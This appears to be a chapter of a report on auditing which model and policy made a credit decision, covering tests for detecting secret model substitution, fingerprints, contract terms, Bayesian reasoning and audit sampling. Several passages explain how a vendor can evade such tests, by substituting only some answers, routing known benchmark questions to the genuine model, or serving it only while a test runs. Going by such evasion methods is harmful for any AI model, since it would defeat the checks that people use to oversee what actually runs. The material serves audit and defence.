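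### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor can use a behavioural test to try to identify the running model from its answers alone. In the two-sample version, the auditor sends the same prompts to the vendor and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, collects several answers from each, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same source.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a method that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It averages this count over pairs of answers from the vendor's model, does the same for pairs from the trusted copy, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average for pairs with one answer from each. Suppose the vendor's model always answers "low risk" and the trusted copy always answers "high risk". Two answers from the same model match at both positions, and answers from different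 models match at one, so the result is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both models always gave the same answer, the result would be 2 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 0.

Real answers vary, so the result is rarely exactly 0 even for identical models. The auditor therefore shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the result, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled results are as large as the original one, she concludes that the two sets differ.

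A vendor can defeat this test by using a cheaper model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large Llama model's answers with answers from an 8-bit copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest vendor. For smaller models, it usually missed the 8-bit copy even when that copy gave every answer. Different serving software can also make an honest vendor's answers look suspicious.

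The other text-based checks they tried also had serious weaknesses:

- Text classifiers, trained on 10,000 samples from each model version, distinguished original from quantised models with 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.
- Asking a model for its name sometimes revealed the family, but a system prompt could make it give a false one. Questions about its size or quantisation got reliable answers less than 5% of the time.
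- Benchmark scores hardly changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A vendor could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.
- With random choice switched off, the answers of two models from several vendors never exactly matched locally generated answers to 100 prompts.

Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token, but a vendor can withhold them. The comparison also requires the claimed model's weights. If the vendor's model is private, nobody outside the company has a trusted copy, and the lender can only compare today's answers with ones it saved earlier. A difference suggests that something changed but doesn't identify the old model or the new one.

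### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for partial substitution of models with public weights. The test starts from the idea that an honest vendor's choice of temperature or default prompt tends to affect all its answers, whereas a vendor that secretly uses a second model for some requests adds a few answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give.

The auditor sends perhaps 200 ordinary prompts and gets one answer to each. She runs the claimed model over every answer and adds up its tokens' surprisal, a number that is larger for less probable tokens. She subtracts the total the model would expect on average and divides by the standard deviation:

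*z* = (observed surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An answer with a surprisal of 62 has a *z* of 4 if the expected surprisal under the model is 50 and the standard deviation is 3. The auditor chooses the single temperature that brings the sum of the 200 *z* values closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the vendor's settings. Then she counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3.

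Honest answers also sometimes exceed 3, so she needs a threshold for how many can do so. She generates answers with her own copy of the model under 16 to 19 plausible set-ups and sets the threshold high enough that the copy passes under all of them. In the main tests, the thresholds were between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 answers from honest services and six substitute models. The 26 honest endpoints (the addresses at which vendors answer requests) served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate among them was 6.9%. To measure detection, the researchers mixed real answers from a substitute with answers from their own copy of the claimed model. The table shows how often the test detected the mixture with 200 requests.

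| Claimed model | Longest answer | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
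| Gemma-4-31B | 30 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |

In 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. Two earlier tests, adapted to the same range of honest set-ups, detected none of it in the short-answer trials. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

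The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. This matters to the lender because a vendor that delays an upgrade, or reverses it on some servers, would be serving that release. The test isn't designed to catch quantisation, since it counts quantised copies as honest set-ups. Endpoints serving 4-bit weights triggered an alarm in at most 1.3% of audits with short answers.

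A vendor can trigger an alarm without switching models. One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the researchers left it out of the honest 26. It triggered an alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. False alarms also add up, as they do with replays. Ten independent audits of the honest endpoint with the 6.9% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm about 51% of the time.

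### When the true model isn't on the list

API-TAIL tests one claimed model, while other methods compare the endpoint with a collection of known models and pick the closest. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built such a collection from 115 open models, most of them small. Its "fingerprint" of each model summarizes the meaning of the model's answers and is not a digest of its files.

Given 80 answers from an unidentified model, the method identified the model correctly 81% of the time, or 90% with a trained classifier. These figures assume that the model is in the collection. If the vendor serves a private version that nobody has added, the closest match will be wrong.

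Hu and colleagues therefore tested rules that let the method return "unknown". When set to accept about 95% of the models in the collection, a simple limit on the distance to the closest match also accepted 83.5% of the models missing from the collection, and a trained rule accepted 52%. A stricter setting of the trained rule reduced this to 18% but also rejected 15.5% of the models in the collection.

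They warn that a false attribution can cause legal and reputational harm, especially when the true model is not among the candidates. Before anyone acts on a match, they call for supporting documents or evidence from the model's weights, and for a way to contest the result. An auditor should have more evidence than a closest match before telling a court that the vendor served a particular cheap model.

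### One past decision

A behavioural test on a live endpoint only provides evidence about the endpoint during the test. If the auditor runs one in October and finds nothing wrong, the vendor may still have used another model in March. A vendor that recognises the test could also serve the correct model until the test ends.

If the weights are public and the lender kept its prompts and answers, the auditor can do better by applying API-TAIL's calculation to 200 logged answers from March. She would have to set a new threshold for loan applications, and answers that contain only a score might be too short to be useful. The result would apply to the answers as a group, not to one applicant's answer. A *z* of 4 for the disputed answer wouldn't prove that a different model produced it, because several of 200 answers from the claimed model can exceed 3.

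If the test correctly shows that the vendor used a different model for a random 10% of its answers in March, there is still a 90% chance, without other evidence, that the disputed score came from the model the vendor named. DiFR can examine individual tokens more closely, but it also needs the claimed model's weights.

### What a contract could require

The lender can ask the vendor to produce the missing evidence when each decision is made. Cai and colleagues suggest that vendors could disclose exact model versions, including quantisation, along with log probabilities and hardware attestations. A lender could turn these suggestions into obligations and add others:

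| Contract term | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| The vendor serves a fixed version and doesn't send requests to another model without the lender's consent | The auditor has a definite promise to compare with the vendor's records |
| Each reply includes a signed digest of the model's files, computed by a documented method | She can later check whether the files the vendor produces are the ones it named |
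| The vendor discloses the number format, default settings, added prompts and filters, and dates every change | She can identify parts of the system that the digest doesn't cover |
| The vendor keeps each version until the period for complaints has ended, and lets an independent auditor run it | She can replay the decision without giving the lender the weights |
| The vendor keeps a signed log entry for each request number | She has a second record, which the lender can't rewrite |
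| The vendor reports serving faults with the affected request numbers | She can find out whether a fault affected the disputed decision |
| The vendor supplies attestation reports, or proofs for a random sample of replies, as Song proposes in FlashProve-Next | She has evidence of what ran that doesn't depend only on the vendor's word |

The signed digest deserves priority because the vendor can provide it without revealing the model. It would still be only the vendor's claim about what ran, but a vendor that signed it in March couldn't show the auditor a more convenient model in October. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy of the files in case the vendor goes out of business or deletes them.

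A small lender may not be able to get these terms from a large vendor. It could instead pay a hosting company to run an open model on servers reserved for the lender, using files the lender has fingerprinted itself. The auditor could then examine and replay the model, though she would still need attestation to show that the hosting company had loaded that model.

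## What a match or a mismatch allows an auditor to conclude

If the codes in a record don't match the lender's files, the auditor can't conclude that a different model made the decision, because the same model may have been packed into different files. A match is also inconclusive, since the recorded code may have come from a configuration file that nobody has edited for a year.

She compares each model and policy with the digest of the preserved files and then with the registry entry for the time of the decision. A policy can pass the first comparison and fail the second, for example if the lender preserved it intact but used it a day before anyone approved it.

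### The main outcomes

In this table, a model or policy code matches if it passes both comparisons. An input fingerprint matches if it equals the digest of the stored input. The auditor has already checked the record's signature, because she can't rely on codes that anyone could have edited.

| Result | What she can conclude | Innocent explanations | Serious explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
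| All three codes match | The record names a preserved, approved model and policy, and the lender still has the input it logged | The record is accurate | The software copied the fingerprint from a file while another model ran, or somebody changed the score before signing | Find out where each code came from, look for attestation and replay the decision |
| Only the model fingerprint differs | The record names different files from the approved ones | A re-saved weight file, a corrected readme or a rollout in progress | An unapproved model, adapter or prompt template | Compare the manifests line by line, then the tensor roots |
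| Only the input fingerprint differs | The stored input isn't exactly what the lender logged | A different canonical form, the wrong salt or a corrected bureau file | Somebody replaced a document after the decision | Compare the digests of the parts, and get copies from the applicant and the bureau |
| Only the policy hash differs | The record names rules that the registry doesn't list for that time | An edited comment, or a server that hadn't loaded an update | Somebody changed a limit without approval | Run the logged policy and the approved one on the logged score |
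| A code is missing | Nothing about that part of the system | Old logging software or a failed program | Somebody switched off logging to hide a change | See whether the gaps share a server, a time or a kind of applicant |
| All codes match, but a replay gives another output | The preserved files and input didn't reproduce the logged result in this replay | Rounding, a different GPU or data outside the codes, such as an unhashed limit | Another model ran, or somebody edited the result | Repeat the replay on the original type of hardware with the original software |

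A single change can make several codes differ. If the lender rewords its prompt template, the model fingerprint changes, and so does the policy hash if the template contains lending rules. The input fingerprint will differ too if the auditor rebuilds the prompt from the new template. When all three codes differ, it is therefore worth checking the template before suspecting three separate changes.

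If the codes match but the output differs, digests from the intermediate stages can narrow down where the replay diverged. *ClinGuard* logs separate digests of the information its clinical agent retrieved, the agent's proposal, the reviewing component's critique and the final set of actions. If a replay reproduces the proposal but not the critique, the auditor can start with the reviewing component.

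Patterns across many records are also useful, although a fault in the serving software may not produce a clear pattern. Anthropic, quoted in InfoQ (2025), said that the three faults in its Claude service that year produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Users' reports therefore didn't point to a single cause. The auditor should sort failed replays by server, hardware type and time before looking for a common explanation.

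A missing code is neither a match nor a mismatch. AIREP, Abak's protocol for decision evidence, keeps such cases apart by giving each comparison between records one of five results. They suit the lender's codes as well:

- *Satisfied*: the policy hash equals the one in the registry.
- *Failure*: the two hashes differ.
- *Missing*: the policy field is empty.
- *Not evaluated*: the record's signature is invalid, so the auditor doesn't go on to compare the hashes.
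- *Indeterminate*: the registry lists two policies for the same server at 10:42, and nothing shows which one applied.

The overall result is "fail" if any check fails, and "incomplete" if none fails but at least one has any of the last three results. A program that reports only "pass" or "fail" has to count incomplete records as one or the other, and an operator has an incentive to count them as passes.

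### Bayes' rule for a match and a mismatch

How much a result should change the auditor's mind depends on how the lender's software obtained the fingerprint. Suppose she believes, before looking at any codes, that 2% of the decisions involved a substitution, meaning that an unapproved model made them. Suppose also that 1% of the records without a substitution have a mismatch for innocent reasons. Both figures are assumptions.

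If the software copies the fingerprint from a configuration file, a substitution will usually leave the fingerprint unchanged. Say that 95% of substitutions still match. If the serving process hashes the weights as it loads them, and hardware attests to that process, a substitution almost always changes the fingerprint. Say that 0.1% still match. Among 100,000 decisions, the auditor would then expect these numbers:

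| Result | Substituted | Not substituted | Chance that such a record is a substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied fingerprint matches | 1,900 | 97,020 | 1.9% |
| Copied fingerprint differs | 100 | 980 | 9% |
| Measured fingerprint matches | 2 | 97,020 | 0.002% |
| Measured fingerprint differs | 1,998 | 980 | 67% |

A match on a measured fingerprint lowers the chance of substitution from 2% to about 1 in 50,000. A match on a copied fingerprint is almost useless because it lowers the chance only to 1.9%, although the two records would look the same.

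Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, set out the same reasoning for courts, using a form of Bayes' rule that works with odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. For a mismatch on a measured fingerprint, it is 0.999/0.01, or about 100. The odds of substitution were 2 to 98 beforehand, or 1 to 49. Multiplying them by the ratio gives about 100 to 49, which corresponds to the 67% probability in the table. For a mismatch on a copied fingerprint, the ratio is only 0.05/0.01, or 5.

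With the figures above, a record with a mismatch has a 67% or 9% chance of being a substitution. Concluding that the chance is 99%, because only 1% of honest records have a mismatch, confuses the probability of a mismatch in an honest record with the probability that a mismatched record is honest. Hicks and colleagues call this error transposing the conditional, and it is also known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

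The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Chance of substitution beforehand | After a mismatch on a copied fingerprint | After a mismatch on a measured fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 2% | 9% | 67% |
| 20% | 56% | 96% |

A regulator that has already caught the lender swapping models might start with a 20% probability of substitution, while the lender's own board might start with 0.1%. Hicks and colleagues describe a division of work in which the court judges how likely each explanation was beforehand and the expert supplies the likelihood ratio. An auditor can likewise report that the mismatch is about 100 times as likely with a substitution as without one. She should also explain how she arrived at the 0.1% and the 1% used to calculate that ratio, because errors in them would make the ratio wrong too.

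The auditor can strengthen the evidence by ruling out innocent mismatches. Suppose that comparing tensors and other files clears 90% of the innocent mismatches and none of the substitutions. For the measured fingerprint, 98 innocent records would remain alongside the 1,998 substitutions, and the chance that a remaining record is a substitution would rise from 67% to about 95%.

The auditor must not multiply the ratio by itself for every record with the same unexplained fingerprint. If one server loads a re-saved file, hundreds of its records will mismatch for that single reason, so together they count as one piece of evidence about what was on the server.

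### An audit of 120,000 records

Suppose the auditor finishes with the March refusal and then checks all the decisions the lender made from July to September 2026. The log for this invented quarter has 120,000 records. Its length agrees with the witness's copy, and there are no gaps in the request numbers that the website assigned. She compares every record with the registry and gets five groups:

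| Group | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model and policy agree with the registry | 117,360 | 97.8% |
| Policy used before its approval | 240 | 0.2% |
| Old model used during a rollout | 1,500 | 1.25% |
| Unknown model digest | 600 | 0.5% |
| No model fingerprint | 300 | 0.25% |

She could report that 2.2% of the records failed, but the figure would be misleading because the four smaller groups have different causes. She examines all 2,640 records in those groups and samples only the large group. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of companies listed in the United States, similarly excludes from the sample any items in an account balance that the auditor decides to examine in full. The standard was written for financial accounts, so it applies here only by analogy.

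On 4 August, the lender lowered its limit from 65 to 62. The registry gives the approval time as 14:00, but 240 records from that morning already carry the new policy hash. The auditor asks for the credit committee's minutes in case the approval came earlier and reached the registry late, but they also give 14:00. The deployment log shows that an engineer activated the new rules at 09:35 because he expected the committee to approve them.

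The lender therefore used an unapproved policy for 240 decisions. The auditor runs both policies on the logged scores and finds that 231 verdicts are the same under both. The new policy refused the other nine applicants, who scored 63, 64 or 65, but the approved policy would have accepted them.

The PCAOB draws this distinction for payments. A payment that lacks evidence of approval has broken a control but may still be proper. The auditor reports 240 breaches of the approval rule and nine refusals that the lender has to reconsider. She also reports the cause, because an engineer rushing calls for a different response than someone trying to refuse particular people.

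The registry lists a new model from 08:00 on 7 September, but 1,500 later records carry the old model's fingerprint. The lender installed the new model on one server at a time over two days. The auditor compares the time of each of these records with the time its server loaded the new weights, and finds that every record was made before the new weights were loaded.

The auditor also checks why the lender replaced the model and finds that it was a routine update. If the lender had withdrawn the old model because of a fault, using it for two more days would have been a problem even with an honest explanation. The servers with the old model received about the same proportion of self-employed applicants as the others, so there is no sign that anyone steered a particular group towards it. She accepts the explanation and asks the lender to record any overlap in the registry next time.

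All 600 records with the unknown digest come from one server. The lender produces a backup of that server's model directory, and the backup's manifest digest equals the unknown one, so the auditor knows she has the files identified in the records. Their tensor root equals that of the approved model. She then finds that the tokenizer, configuration, prompt template and adapter are also identical. The only difference is that a storage program had split the weights into five files. The lender adds the new digest to the registry with a note of what it covers.

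The 300 records with missing fingerprints come from one server on one weekend, after an update broke the program that hashed the model. The server's error log supports this. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who can't apply the planned test or a suitable alternative to an item should ordinarily count it as a deviation, and should consider why she couldn't test it.

Replay is a suitable alternative here. The lender still has the inputs for 280 of the records, and the approved model reproduces their outputs within the tolerance the auditor set in advance. The auditor reports that these outputs are consistent with the approved model and that the fingerprints are still missing. She counts the other 20 records as deviations.

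| Finding | Records |
|---|---|
| Explained by the rollout or by re-saved files | 2,100 |
| No fingerprint, but replay is consistent with the approved model | 280 |
| Unapproved policy | 240 |
| No fingerprint and no input to replay | 20 |

That leaves 260 deviations, or about 0.2% of the quarter's total. The PCAOB gives 5% or less as a tolerable rate for an auditor who intends to rely heavily on a control, and 0.2% is far below that. But the low rate doesn't help the nine applicants. Under the standard, auditors should consider the nature and cause of deviations as well as their frequency.

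### A clean sample of 300

The 117,360 records that agree with the registry might still name a model that didn't run. The auditor replays 300 of them, drawn at random from the whole quarter, and none fails.

A sample with no mismatches doesn't prove that every record is sound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three, which drug safety researchers use when a trial finds no side effects. Dividing 3 by the number of cases examined gives an upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence. For 300 replays, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. The sampling formula for replays gives almost the same answer, since if 1% of records were unsound, the chance of finding no mismatches in 300 replays would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

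One per cent of 117,360 records is about 1,170, so the clean sample is compatible with no bad records or with several hundred. The auditor can say that if more than 1% had been bad, a clean sample would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Concluding that there is a 95% chance that fewer than 1% are bad would again transpose the conditional. To calculate that chance, she would also need to state how likely she thought different rates of bad records were before she drew the sample.

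In an example from PCAOB's standard, the tolerable rate is 5% and a sample of 60 has no deviations, so the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3/60 is 5%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection method was before drawing comfort from a count of zero. If a replay exposes only 60% of bad records, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%, or nearly 2,000 records. The limit also changes quickly if the sample isn't perfectly clean:

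| Result of 300 replays | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No failures | 1.0% |
| One failure | 1.6% |
| Two failures | 2.1% |
| Five failures | 3.5% |

The last row would apply if the lender had lost the inputs for five of the sampled records and the auditor counted them as failures, as the PCAOB's standard ordinarily requires. A lender that deletes its inputs early therefore gets a worse result even if every decision was sound.

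The limit applies only to records in the log. The PCAOB likewise warns that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones, so the auditor still has to compare the log with the credit bureau's bill.

### Wording the findings

Readers of an audit report often mistake a narrow finding for a broader one. The same problem arises with DNA evidence, because a laboratory can establish whose DNA is on an object without establishing how it got there. *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* gives the example of a person whose DNA is on the handle of a knife used in a stabbing. He may have held the knife, or he may have shaken hands with the attacker.

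An auditor can establish which model a fingerprint in a decision record belongs to without knowing how the fingerprint got there. Under European forensic guidance quoted in *The Importance of Critically Examining the Level of Propositions*, a finding about the source of a trace is acceptable only where there is no risk that the court will misread it as a finding about what somebody did. By that standard, an auditor who reports a matching fingerprint should also report what she knows about the runtime link between the model and the decision.

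| Link | Overstated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | "The approved model made this decision." | "The model fingerprint in record 5118 equals the digest we computed from the files that the lender preserved as its approved March model." |
| Runtime | "The hardware report proves that nobody could have used another model." | "According to a valid hardware report from 12 March, the measured server program loaded weights with this digest. We read the program's source code, and we assume that the chip and its firmware were sound." |
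| Decision | "The replay proves that the model gave this applicant a score of 71 on 12 March." | "We ran the preserved model and policy on the logged input and got a score of 71 and a refusal, as we would expect if the record is accurate. The replay doesn't show when or where the original calculation took place." |

If the lender has no hardware report, the auditor should write of the runtime link, "The only evidence we found of which model was running is the lender's own log."

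An auditor can also report too little. Hicks and colleagues warn that bare observations can mislead readers who need an expert to interpret them. "The model fingerprint doesn't match" is accurate for the 600 records from the re-saved files, but a judge might take it as evidence that the model was substituted. The auditor should add that the tensors and all the other files were the same.

When she gives a likelihood ratio, she has to attach the word "if" to the explanations and not to the result:

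- *Wrong:* "It is 100 times more likely that another model made this decision."
- *Right:* "This mismatch is about 100 times as likely if an unapproved model made the decision as it is if the approved model did."

Hicks and colleagues suggest starting the sentence with the results, which makes the error harder to make. They also advise experts to say that they will review their opinion if the circumstances change. Here, the lender might later admit that its software copied the fingerprint from a file, which would lower the ratio for a mismatch from 100 to 5.

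Brömme proposes a fixed form for such findings, with six parts. For the disputed refusal, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The refusal in record 5118, 12 March 2026 |
| Property | The record names a model that the lender has preserved |
| Mechanism | A SHA-256 manifest digest in a signed record, and a log hash that the witness stored that morning |
| Assumptions | The auditor used the March rules for building the manifest, and the witness's copy is genuine |
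| Limitation | The finding doesn't establish that the model was running |
| Threat | The lender shows the auditor a different model after the complaint |

The last entry is useful because evidence that protects against one kind of dishonesty may not protect against another. This finding makes it hard for the lender to replace the model in October, but it does not protect against a lender that ran a different model in March and logged the approved fingerprint.

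### A full match and a bad decision

The decision to refuse the applicant may have been wrong even if the auditor establishes all three links, showing that the approved model was running, that it received the logged input and gave a score of 71, and that the policy required a refusal. The credit bureau could have sent another person's file, or the model could treat irregular income as a sign of risk when it isn't.

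Bicakci notes that attestation in his design for grant applications doesn't show that the model is accurate, that the scoring criteria are valid or that the training data were free of bias. A poor model that an agency applies consistently will produce what he calls "attestable but poor evaluations".

A replay on the same program can also match when the verdict is wrong, because the program can misapply the policy the same way each time. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested a prototype that chooses among actions according to written policies. It agreed with the published verdicts in all 42 cases that he could encode from one collection of policies. A second collection, for a different kind of system, exposed three defects in his design. One was the assumption that anything not forbidden is allowed, which would have reversed every authorisation policy in that collection. A program with this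 defect could load the right policy and log the right hash but still give the wrong verdict.

A fuller record can at least help an applicant see how the system reached its decision. Chernov's format lists the policies that applied, the alternatives the system considered and the reasons for rejecting them. In his evaluation, it contained enough information to answer all six audit questions, which he chose himself, while an ordinary log of approvals and refusals contained enough to answer two. The recorded reasons may still be bad, even if they follow correctly from a rule, because the rule itself may be bad.

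To find out whether the lender's decisions were accurate, somebody has to compare the scores with what borrowers later repaid. Testing for unfair treatment takes other evidence, such as the results of paired test applications. A lawyer has to judge whether the policy was lawful. The codes help with all three tasks by identifying the model and policy to examine, so that nobody wastes time testing a model the lender had already replaced.

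An auditor can't settle these questions from a mismatch either. The 600 records with the unknown digest came from the same weights and rules as the rest, and 231 of the 240 applicants under the early policy got the same verdict they would have received under the approved policy.
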